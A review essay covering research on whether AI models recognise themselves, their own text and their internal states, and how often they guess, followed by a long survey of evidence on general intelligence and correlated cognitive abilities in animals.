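A robot can use timing to pick out its reflection without knowing what it looks like. It moves its arm at irregular times, records the commands, and tracks everything that moves in its camera image. If a patch of the image always starts moving a fraction of a second after a command, the program labels that patch as part of the robot. It doesn't label a person walking past, because their movements don't follow the commands. Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati of Yale used timing in this way with a robot called Nico in the 2000s. The method resembles Povinelli's account of how chimpanzees pass the mirror test. To touch a mark, the robot must also work out which point on its body matches the mark's position in the mirror.

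Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *MirrorBench* that earlier robot experiments simplified the mirror test or gave the robot too much prior knowledge. They tested 18 general-purpose models that handle both images and text. Each model controlled the hand of a simulated body that had a mark on it and faced a mirror. At each step, the model saw an image of the scene and moved the hand in one of six directions. It succeeded if it brought the hand close enough to the mark using at most ten more moves than the minimum needed.

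The scenes were the same at all four levels, but the written help changed.

| Level | Help given to the model | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror, and here is how to reason about it step by step | 50% |
| 1 | There is a mirror | 27% |
| 2 | No mention of the mirror | 0% |
| 3 | No mention of the mirror, or of the mark being on the model's own body | 3% |

People succeeded in every trial. A program that moved the hand at random succeeded in 1.5 percent of trials, so the 3 percent success rate at the hardest level is not evidence of self-recognition.

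Some models did worse than random movement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought the hand closer to the mark on 67 percent of its moves with full help, but on only 27 percent at level 2, compared with 49 percent for random movement. According to Guo and colleagues, such results occur because some models keep aiming for the body in the mirror instead of the real one.

Even with full help, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed half the time, so part of the difficulty was judging positions in pictures. But that can't explain why its success rate fell from 50 percent to zero on identical scenes when it was no longer told about the mirror. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

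### Recognising one's own text

Text is a more natural medium for testing a language model, but early studies of whether models recognise their own writing had conflicting results. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could distinguish its text from human text. The same year, Tim Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to identify their own answer mostly picked the one they rated best, regardless of who wrote it.

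In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones. Each model had written a tenth of them. When the models had to name the author from a list, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a yes-or-no version, they averaged 82 percent on the short texts and 72 percent on the longer ones, below the 90 percent a model could score by always denying authorship.

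At least 94 percent of the models' attributions went to GPT and Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated these families with high quality. GPT-5 once ruled itself out as the author, writing that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, explain much of the disagreement between studies. They tested up to 21 models and found that scores depended on the type of text and the format of the question. Models generally did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. They also tended to claim the better text as their own, so they scored very well against weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. A strong model can therefore appear to recognise itself when it is only recognising good writing. But St. Amand and colleagues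 estimated that, when choosing between two texts, most models would still score somewhat above chance against an equally capable model, so the preference for better writing doesn't explain all of the results.

Some information about authorship is also present inside models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about each next word as they processed a text. Every model was less uncertain with its own text than with any other model's, as expected, since a model writes by choosing words it finds likely. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a simple classifier that could separate model-written summaries from human ones using a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Neither result shows that a model can use this information to answer a question about who wrote something.

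Pascal (2026), in *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?*, argues that a better test would resemble the one in which dogs sniffed altered samples of their own urine. In one informal trial with Google's Gemma 4, the blogger changed every "g" to "sg" in the model's earlier replies and kept chatting about James Bond films. In its reasoning before its third reply, Gemma remarked on the odd spelling. But a model might notice such spelling in anyone's text.

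### Marking a message and recognising it

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, distinguish two abilities that earlier studies had treated as one. A model may process its own messages differently from those of others, which they compare to a cricket suppressing its response to its own chirps. It may also be able to report which messages are its own, which they compare to passing the mirror test.

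Researchers placed the same text in a conversation as the model's message, the user's message or a system message (usually the developer's instructions). A model counted as marking its own messages if its activations for the first version were distinct from those for the other two. It counted as recognising them if, when asked who wrote the message, it answered "you" (meaning the model) clearly more often for its own messages than for the others.

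Of 25 models, 13 marked their own messages, and seven of those 13 also recognised them. None of the other 12 recognised their own messages. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance that all seven models that recognised their messages would be among the 13 that marked them would be about four in 1,000.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations of six models that did recognise their messages. When they replaced the few values that carried the mark with values from the user's version, the models stopped labelling their own messages as theirs. Adding the mark to a user's message made the models label it as their own more often, though the size of the effect varied. The edited models could still do arithmetic and report what a message contained, so the edits had not simply damaged them. These results are good evidence that recognition depends on the mark.

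However, the researchers supplied the text, so the test concerns the label on a message rather than its real author. A person can similarly identify their own messages in a chat by the side of the screen they appear on, without recognising their own style. A model could pass this test and fail the one used by Bai and colleagues.

Formatting also affects whether a model recognizes its own messages. The chat format for Qwen3.8-27B normally adds an empty space for reasoning to the model's own messages. Removing it lowered the probability that the model would claim its message from 0.79 to 0.10, though the model still claimed 63 percent of its messages if it reasoned before answering.

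### Reporting on internal states

Introspection is harder to test because researchers need to know what is happening inside the model before they can check its report. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this by adding a known concept to the model's activations. Lindsey first recorded the activations as the model prepared to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

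To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and identify it correctly. It also had to report noticing something before naming the thought, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own reply.

Lindsey injected patterns representing concepts into Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, the model succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so its successes did not just reflect a general tendency to agree. In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

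Another experiment tested whether a model could tell which replies it had intended. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether it was an accident. The model normally answered yes. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for that word to the model's activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model apparently judged its intentions by its earlier activations, even when those had been altered.

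*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar detection in open models, with no false alarms under several wordings of the question. Detecting an injection and naming the concept relied on largely different parts of the network. When the researchers suppressed one model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7 percent. A low score may therefore partly reflect how developers trained a model to talk about itself.

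### Whether detecting something odd is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models in these experiments detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they did not alter the activations but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had done well on the original task, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the possible answers included prompt manipulation, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The Claude models that Lindsey studied were not available for Singh and colleagues to test.

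Singh and colleagues also argue that correct reports would not be enough to show introspection. A simple alarm that went off whenever some internal number got too high could detect injections, but few people would call that introspection. They want evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, and they think this will require studying how it produces its reports.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. On this view, a model's report counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal change, does not come from reading the model's own output, and does not simply turn the change into words. Similarly, a person with a fever who notices feeling strange but wrongly blames lunch still knows something about their own state.

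The reply is reasonable if introspection means having some access to one's internal state. But the criticism still limits what the experiments show, because a model that reports an injected thought when it has only read a strange prompt has answered the question incorrectly.

Other results suggest that the ability is narrow. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections in small models shifted answers towards "yes" just as much on unrelated questions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a state associated with pain changed the models' behaviour, but the models almost never reported the state more often than in matched control trials. They could learn to name it without error, so the information was there, but as with the models that marked their messages and did not recognise them, having the information did not guarantee being able to report it.

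### Knowing what one does not know

Another kind of self-knowledge is knowing which questions one can answer. Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test, and a language model can decline a factual question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its guessing rate is 10 out of the 40 it did not answer correctly, or 25 percent. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate".

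Models with similar overall ability differ greatly on this measure. The overall scores below and the guessing rate for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The firm reported the other guessing rates in October.

| Model | Overall score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Above 60 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
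| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart overall, but Claude guessed more than four times as often. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model guesses. It does seem to reward models for guessing less, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's improvement partly to fewer hallucinations.

A low guessing rate does not prove self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the share of correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest share, at 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on a score that penalises wrong guesses.

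Developers can also train a model to decline more often without making it better at judging what it knows. Researchers could check for this by making the model answer the questions it had declined, much as Hampton did with the monkeys. If its accuracy on those questions were nearly as high as on the ones it chose to answer, the model would be cautious but poor at judging what it knows.

### Whether the measures agree

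None of these studies gave the same group of models all the tests, so we cannot calculate how closely mirror scores, text recognition, introspection and guessing rates correlate. The evidence suggests that results can differ even between closely related measures. In Li and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 31B recognised its own message when the message answered a user's request but not when it opened the conversation. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 was best at detecting thoughts injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Injections were best at changing its view of its own intentions at an earlier point, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

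Some evidence also suggests that models that do well on one test tend to do well on closely related ones. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text in one format, the models' scores generally improved in other formats. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best on most of Lindsey's introspection tests. But these results only link variants of text recognition or different introspection tasks, so they give little reason to expect that a model that is good at judging which questions to decline would recognise its body in a mirror.

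In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose testing "awareness" with a battery of tasks. They define awareness as the ability to take in, store and use information to pursue a goal, which leaves open whether a system has experiences. They suggest scoring a system separately on its awareness of space, time, its own body, its own processing, and the actions it can take. MirrorBench would mostly inform the scores for space and the body, while introspection tests and guessing rates would inform the score for processing.

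A battery of tests can reduce the errors of a single test. In the invented example of 200 animals, passing one test raised the chance of self-awareness from 50 to 83 percent. Suppose a system must pass at least two of three tests, each with the same error rates as that one. If the errors are independent, half of the self-aware systems still pass, but the share of other systems that pass falls from 10 percent to less than 3 percent. A pass then raises the chance of self-awareness from 50 to about 95 percent.

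The improvement is smaller if the tests share a weakness. A model that tends to say "yes" could pass several introspection tests for that reason alone, and one that favours good writing could pass several tests of text recognition. Meertens and colleagues therefore want tasks that vary the conditions and suit the system being tested, but they leave the choice of tasks to future work.

More awareness does not always make a machine better at a particular job. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment that varied how much information a swarm of warehouse robots had about the locations of boxes and about their own faults. The robots were not most efficient when they had the most information about both.

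## How strongly abilities correlate in animals, and why not more

Within a species, an animal that does well on one test of cognition tends to do slightly better than average on others. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and found an average of 0.185. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.087 to 0.287, so the true average is very probably above zero but small. If scores follow a bell curve, an animal that is above average on one test has about a 56 percent chance of being above average on another, compared with 50 percent if the tests were unrelated.

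Poirier and colleagues consider this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals. Yet many researchers have reported a general factor. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* says that it has been found in humans, other primates, mice, dogs and some birds, and that it typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in scores.

### Reports of a general factor

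Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one task, a tamarin had to reach around a transparent barrier to get a piece of cereal instead of reaching straight into the barrier. In another, called A-not-B, it saw food go behind barrier A five times and then behind barrier B, and had to look behind B. Another task was to catch a raisin swinging on a cable tie.

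A model with a single general factor fitted the results adequately. The tasks' loadings, which are their correlations with that factor, ranged from 0.25 for catching the raisin to 0.54 for A-not-B. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that most are quite small by human standards. In such a model, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. The average over all 55 pairs of tasks is about 0.12, which is lower than the average that Poirier and colleagues found. The tamarins' abilities therefore correlate only weakly, even though the paper's title attributes general intelligence to them.

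*Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* also reports a common factor above several narrower abilities in dogs, but describes it as only a statistical construct for now. Before calling the factor general intelligence, the researchers wanted to know whether it was related to traits such as a tendency to explore, which is associated with faster learning in several species.

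In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024), 22 pigeons did touchscreen tasks, though not every bird did every task. The tasks measured how well the birds learned which pictures went together, remembered a colour over a short delay, and adjusted when the researchers swapped which colour brought food, as well as how fast they pecked a target. When Flaim and Blaisdell analysed all the tasks together, they found two dimensions, which accounted for 36 and 32 percent of the variation. When they left out the speed task, all the other measures loaded positively on one dimension, which accounted for 44 or 45 percent of their variation.

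They left it out because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But the conclusion depends on that choice. Only four measures remained, and two came from the same memory task. Flaim and Blaisdell acknowledge that they had too few birds. The pigeons also ranged in age from 1 to 18 years, and older birds tended to do worse on some tasks but not others.

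### Reports of separate abilities

Other studies have found clusters of abilities. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) summarises an analysis by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who tested chimpanzees in 15 areas of physical and social cognition. One factor covered the spatial areas, another covered two physical and two social areas, and no factor covered the rest. In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), wild Australian magpies were given three physical tasks and one social task, in which they had to remember where they had seen another bird find food. The physical tasks clustered together, but the social task formed a separate dimension.

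*Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes* (Wen, Malchin and colleagues, 2026) reports on six rhesus monkeys that did four tasks in each of 338 sessions. The tasks tested working memory, keeping that memory up to date, resisting distraction, and learning new rules. The monkeys had three profiles. Two monkeys were relatively poor at everything except resisting distraction, three were relatively poor at resisting distraction, and one did well on all four tasks. Measures from different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.024.

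That number is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it looks, because it measures something narrower than the 0.185 from Poirier and colleagues. Wen and colleagues were looking for variation that the measures shared beyond the differences between individual monkeys, so the number mostly reflects whether a monkey that does better than usual on one task on a given day also does better than usual on the others. Whether the monkeys that are good at one task are also good at the rest is a separate question, and six animals are too few to answer it, particularly when one of them was best overall.

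### Why both kinds of report can be right

A general factor can account for a respectable share of the variation even when the correlations are weak. Suppose we have k tests, that every pair correlates at r, and that we rescale each test so that its variance is 1. The total variance is then k. The best single dimension gives every test the same weight, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing one by the other gives its share:

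share of variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.185, a single factor can explain (1 + 5 × 0.185) ÷ 6, or 32 percent, of the variation in scores. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers often call a single factor g if it loads positively on every task and explains more than 30 percent of the variation. The factor from six typical animal tests would therefore qualify as g.

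The share also depends heavily on the number of tests.

| Number of tests | Unrelated tests | Tests correlating at 0.185 | Tests correlating at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 52% |
| 6 | 17% | 32% | 47% |
| 15 | 7% | 24% | 40% |

Giving the same animals 15 tests instead of six would lower the share of variation explained by the general factor, g, from 32 to 24 percent, so comparing shares across species is misleading. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically explains around 40 percent of the variation in human scores. IQ tests usually have 11 to 17 parts, and with 15 parts, 40 percent implies an average correlation of 0.36. Flaim and Blaisdell cite mouse experiments in which g explained 38 to 43 percent, but those used five tasks, which implies an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.29.

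The size of the largest factor also doesn't show whether the abilities form clusters. For example, it would be almost the same in two different sets of six tests. In one set, every pair of tests correlates at 0.185. In the other, the tests form two clusters of three, with correlations of 0.4 within each cluster and 0.04 between them.

| | Even correlations | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.185 | 0.184 |
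| Share of the largest dimension | 32% | 32% |
| Share of the next largest | 14% | 28% |

The largest dimension alone would show the same general factor in both sets, but the even set needs only one dimension and the clustered set needs two. The pigeon results with the speed task included, at 36 and 32 percent, look like the clustered set.

Small samples make the disagreement worse. With 22 animals, a true correlation of 0.185 can easily be measured as anything from about −0.26 to 0.56. Some pairs of tests will then seem closely related and others opposed by chance, and an analysis may group tests into clusters on that basis. Chance also inflates the largest dimension, so that even unrelated tests give it more than the share in the table. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, points out that the underlying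 correlations are often weak. In three earlier studies that had looked for a single factor, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25.

### How much noise explains

Test scores can correlate weakly because the abilities are weakly related or because the tests measure them badly. An animal's score depends partly on luck, such as whether a noise distracted it. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to this random error.

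Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.37, and we measure each with a test whose reliability is 0.5. Half of the variation in each test's scores is then luck. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other, so it adds to the variation in each without adding to what they share. The variance of each test doubles, what they share stays the same, and the correlation falls by half to 0.185. The general formula is:

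observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Animals' abilities could therefore correlate about as strongly as human test scores do, and poor tests could be hiding this. To find out, researchers have to test the same animals repeatedly, which they seldom do.

Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, did so with 43 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. They tested the apes every two weeks for about a year and a half. There were five main tasks:

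- The ape could follow a person's gaze to the ceiling.
- It could find food from the rattle of a shaken cup.
- It could infer from the silence of a shaken cup that the food was in the other one.
- It could choose seven pieces of food over five.
- It could wait 20 seconds for two pellets instead of taking one at once. (This task was only in the second half of the study.)

Reliability was about 0.75 or higher for most tasks, but only 0.47 for choosing between quantities. Apes as a group dependably chose the larger quantity, but the task was a poor measure of which apes were better at it. This problem is common because it is hard to measure differences between animals with a task that nearly all of them can do.

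If both tests have a reliability of 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.185 corresponds to a true one of 0.25. Moods and other temporary states can also affect scores. Bohn and colleagues found that stable differences between apes made up more than 75 percent of the reliable variation, so stable ability accounts for at least 56 percent of the variation in scores (0.75 × 0.75). Correcting for both measurement error and temporary states raises the correlation from 0.185 to at most 0.33. If tests of other animals were as good as these, noise would explain part of why the correlations are weak, but most pairs of abilities would still be only loosely related.

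Bohn and colleagues also estimated the correlations between the apes' abilities with the noise removed. In the first half of the study, the only substantial correlation was between choosing quantities and inferring from silence. In the second half, they found it again, along with four others. Gaze following had little to do with most of the other abilities, and noise can't explain this, because the researchers measured gaze following reliably. The apes were never rewarded for looking up at the empty ceiling, and doing so may reflect interest in people more than reasoning.

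Even the substantial correlations do not show that the tasks draw on a shared reasoning ability. Bohn and colleagues mention that some apes may be more attentive or motivated than others on every task. The sample also combined four species, and differences between them affected the correlations. Orangutans, for example, were the best at using the rattle and the least likely to follow gaze. A sample of 43 apes is too small to separate out these effects.

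Tests of other animals are probably noisier. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues) reports an average repeatability, the share of variation that comes from consistent differences between individuals, of only 0.15 to 0.28. Dividing the average correlation of 0.185 by 0.28 gives a true correlation of 0.66, which would be strong, but dividing it by 0.15 gives 1.23, which is impossible. The two averages come from different collections of tests and animals, so combining them does not give a trustworthy estimate. They do show that noise could be hiding much of the correlation between abilities in animals other than great apes.

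The pheasant study supports this. Its birds learned which of two colours marked food in several versions of the task, and their scores on the different versions were mostly weakly correlated. If scores on two colour tests barely correlate, a weak correlation between a colour test and a memory test is poor evidence that learning and memory are separate. Poirier's average could therefore understate how closely abilities are related, though the ape results suggest that better tests would not make all the correlations strong.

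### Differences between species

Comparisons between species have produced much higher correlations. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden food. They added an existing collection of reports of deception, which gave them at least one report for each of 62 species.

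The ten correlations between these five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and averaged 0.6. Tool use correlated at 0.74 with extracting food and at 0.69 with social learning. One dimension accounted for 65 percent of the variation. When Reader and colleagues added the breadth of each species' diet, the share of fruit in it and the size of its social groups, the figure fell to 47 percent for the 44 species with enough data. This is unsurprising, because group size was almost unrelated to most of the other measures.

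Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so counting chimpanzees and bonobos as two independent cases exaggerates the evidence. When Reader and colleagues corrected for ancestry, the main dimension still accounted for 53 percent of the variation in the five measures. They conclude that these abilities evolved together and that high general intelligence arose at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

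These measures are counts of published sightings, so a species that many people study will have more reports of everything, which alone would make all the measures correlate. Observers may also be quicker to credit a chimpanzee than a lemur with deception or invention. Reader and colleagues adjusted the counts for the number of articles about each species and got equivalent results when they left out the great apes. Across 18 groups of primates, the combined score also correlated at about 0.6 with performance in laboratory tests, which reporting habits in the field should not affect.

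These checks deal with the worst of the problem but not all of it. Reader and colleagues removed most reports that fitted two categories, such as the invention of a new tool, but let a single report count both as social learning and as something else, because the animal that learns a skill is not the one that first had it. A paper about young chimpanzees learning to crack nuts could therefore still raise two scores. The measures for tool use also depend on very few kinds of animals. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins account for 96 percent of recorded cases among primates. Counts of sightings also miss abilities that animals have no opportunity to show. Rooks would score zero for tool use in the wild, although captive rooks are good at it.

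An earlier analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published laboratory experiments on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) rather than using sightings. Banerjee and colleagues report that a general factor correctly predicted which of two genera would do better on a task 85 percent of the time. For individual tamarins, the same kind of prediction was correct only 64.5 percent of the time. But laboratories often use different procedures for different species, so some apparent differences between species may come from the procedures.

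Amici and colleagues reduced this problem by reanalysing how 99 animals from seven primate species did on comparable versions of 17 tasks. The tasks covered four areas: resisting an impulse, remembering where food was, following food as cups changed places, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. General differences between species accounted for 17 percent of the variation, and differences that depended on the area accounted for another 17 percent. Almost all the rest was unexplained, which is normal when animals get only a few trials.

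Spider monkeys did much better than the other six species at choosing the right cloth or string, for example, while orangutans did especially well at resisting impulses. Great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. These findings fit the mixed results from comparing tool-using birds with relatives that don't use tools.

The results of Amici and colleagues are better evidence about those seven species than counts of sightings would be, but they do not refute Reader and colleagues. All seven species are among the better performers in Deaner's comparison, and a correlation usually shrinks when the members of a group are similar. Amici and colleagues argue that this similarity could also have made a general factor easier to find. They suspect that the choice of tasks matters more, because Deaner's experiments included tool use, at which great apes do well, and hardly any tests of impulse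 control. Different people also tested different species, so part of the effect of area could be due to the experimenter. But the effect was about as large, at 13 percent, among the three monkey species that Amici had tested alone.

Correlations between species may be higher than those between individuals for statistical reasons. An average over many animals or many reports is less affected by chance than one animal's score. Species also differ from each other much more than members of one species do, and greater variation tends to raise correlations.

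### Separate pressures, separate skills

Evolution can improve one ability without improving others. Burkart and colleagues, who defend general intelligence, explain why one might expect this. When a species meets the same problem over many generations, natural selection can produce a dedicated solution, often called a module, which is quick and dependable and needs less brain tissue than a general ability. For example, a bird that lives on stored food can evolve a remarkable memory for places without becoming better at anything else.

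Bräuer and colleagues argue that there is "not one cognition". Several well-known theories attribute a whole set of skills to one cause, such as living in complicated societies or handling difficult food. They accept that evidence supports each theory but think that none is a complete explanation. They think a species' skills reflect everything in its surroundings, and they compare three animals that they know well.

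Chimpanzees keep track of what others can see, and they look in anticipation towards where a person wrongly believes an object is. But they have trouble with human pointing. Bräuer and colleagues find this unsurprising, because wild chimpanzees compete for food and have little reason to expect one another to reveal where it is hidden.

Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years and are good at following pointing. They do less well on tasks that involve simple physical connections. In 2005, Britta Osthaus and colleagues gave dogs two crossed strings, one of them tied to a treat. The dogs tended to pull the wrong string, the one whose near end was in line with the treat.

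New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and, as the planning experiments showed, can choose the right one for a coming task. In 2015, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues gave them a problem that required two birds to pull the two ends of a string at the same time. The crows sometimes succeeded, but they did not seem to understand that they needed a partner.

These three profiles are good evidence that a species' level on one ability does not determine its level on another. They are weaker evidence against a general factor. Even if two abilities correlated at 0.6 across species, as in the data of Reader and colleagues, about 30 percent of species would be above average on one and below average on the other, so uneven species would be easy to find. Amici and colleagues likewise write that reversals between species are common, and that the real issue is how much of the variation a common factor can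 explain.

Selection can even push abilities in opposite directions. Bräuer and colleagues describe a hypothesis that breeding animals for tameness made them more attentive to social signals but worse at remembering places. If so, those two abilities would be negatively correlated across domestic and wild species.

### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

Abilities may also correlate weakly because one name covers several mechanisms. Burkart and colleagues mention digging wasps that measure a hole before placing a larva and its food inside. If something interrupts the sequence at any point, the wasp has to start over. Its behaviour looks like planning but comes from a fixed routine, so we have no reason to expect a wasp with a better routine to be better at anything else.

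The same test can also measure different things in different species. In mice and birds, how well an animal learns that one cue leads to food correlates with its general performance. But in an early study of children, how well they learned which picture brought a reward was unrelated to IQ, and in people only harder tasks of this kind show the correlation. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that the simple version is new and difficult for an animal that has never seen a screen, whereas people have had years of schooling with similar material.

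A task may measure different things at different stages. In the pigeon experiment, the researchers repeatedly swapped which colour brought food. Performance after the first two swaps was unrelated to performance after the third, fourth and fifth, which correlated with each other at 0.6 to 0.74. The early swaps probably tested how a bird coped with surprise, and the later ones how well it had learned that swaps happen. Stopping after two swaps would have produced a different correlation between "flexibility" and memory.

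An animal's relative scores in different areas also depend on what the tasks demand. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a test battery by Herrmann and colleagues on which two-and-a-half-year-old children and chimpanzees did about equally well at physical problems, while the children did far better at social ones. But a human gave the social tests, so the children were dealing with their own species and the chimpanzees were not, which may explain part of the difference.

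### Why the correlations are still positive

The average correlation between abilities is small but positive, whereas it should be close to zero if every ability evolved separately. There are several explanations for the positive correlation.

Burkart and colleagues argue for general intelligence, an ability to reason and learn that helps with many kinds of problem. They acknowledge that it needs a lot of brain tissue, and that an animal that has to work out each solution may get it wrong. They think this ability can evolve when young animals learn useful skills from experienced ones, because learning is then faster and safer.

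They also argue that general learning can produce uneven profiles. An animal can practise a learned skill until it becomes automatic and looks like an inherited module. Young New Caledonian crows, which take a year or more to make pandanus tools properly, could be an example. A species may be excellent at one thing and poor at another because of what its members practise. Uneven skills are therefore weaker evidence that abilities evolved separately, though this doesn't show that general learning produced any particular skill.

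Burkart and colleagues want evidence that a general factor reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour before they accept it as proof of general intelligence. It seems to do so in humans, whose g correlates at 0.72 on average with working memory and predicts success at school and work. In mice, too, overall performance on learning tasks correlates with working memory. Rodent studies increasingly provide such evidence, they write, but researchers have hardly looked for it in primates and birds.

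The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold does not require a general ability. In his model, the mind has many small components, and each task uses some of them. Two tasks correlate because they happen to share some components. Suppose two tasks each depend equally on ten components that vary independently between animals, and two of those components are shared. The shared components account for 2/10 of the variance in each task, so the correlation is 0.2, which is very close to the average that Poirier and colleagues found.

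If each pair among six tasks shares two components that no other task uses, then each task uses ten components, two for each of its five partners. Nothing in this mind is general, because each component serves only two tasks. Yet every pair of tasks correlates at 0.2, and by the earlier formula a single factor accounts for 33 percent of the variation, enough to count as g under the 30 percent convention.

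In real animals, some components probably matter for many tasks. Eyesight, attention, calmness around people and interest in food could each help an animal in most laboratory tests. Amici and colleagues suggest that working memory could be one such component and might explain the general differences they found between species.

Another possibility is that abilities start out independent and strengthen each other as they develop. In this model, proposed by Han van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, an animal with a better memory learns more from each attempt at a problem, and solving problems gives it more to remember. Flaim and Blaisdell describe another theory, in which one weak process limits performance on every task.

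All these accounts predict positive correlations, so finding them does little to show which account is right. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object to Burkart's argument on these grounds in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. They regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction and deny that a pattern in scores reveals what kind of processes produced it or how those processes evolved. Thomson's model shows that they are right about the statistics. Burkart and colleagues could still be right about mice, but their case has to depend on the further evidence they themselves ask for. Improving one ability experimentally and checking which others improve with it would be more informative than finding another correlation.

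### Which of the four abilities researchers have measured together

Most of these correlations do not involve the abilities people usually treat as signs of intelligence. Test batteries for animals mostly cover learning, impulse control, memory and getting at food. Reader and colleagues include tool use but not memory, planning or self-recognition. The table lists the evidence from these studies and the earlier experiments for each pair of abilities.

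| Pair | Measured together? | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and tool use | Partly | Deaner's comparison of genera covers both, and Amici and colleagues tested memory alongside a task close to tool use |
| Memory and planning | No | Scrub jays do well on tests of each, but there are no paired scores for a group of animals |
| Planning and tool use | Only in tasks that require both | Apes, ravens and crows had to save or choose tools, so one score covers both abilities |
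| Memory and self-recognition | No | Scrub jays have good episodic-like memory but showed no self-recognition |
| Planning and self-recognition | No | Some species have taken both kinds of test, in separate experiments |
| Tool use and self-recognition | No | Some species have taken both kinds of test, in separate experiments |

Memory and tool use are the only two of these abilities whose correlation has come close to being properly measured. In the tests that Amici and colleagues analysed, animals had to find food under one of three cups after 30 seconds or 30 minutes, and to pull a cloth with food lying on it. The cloth task is not quite tool use, because the researchers had already put the cloth in place. Spider monkeys did best at the cloth task and also remembered better than capuchins and macaques. Capuchins did better than macaques at the cloth and string tasks but worse than gorillas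 on memory. Amici and colleagues did not report a correlation between memory and tool use.

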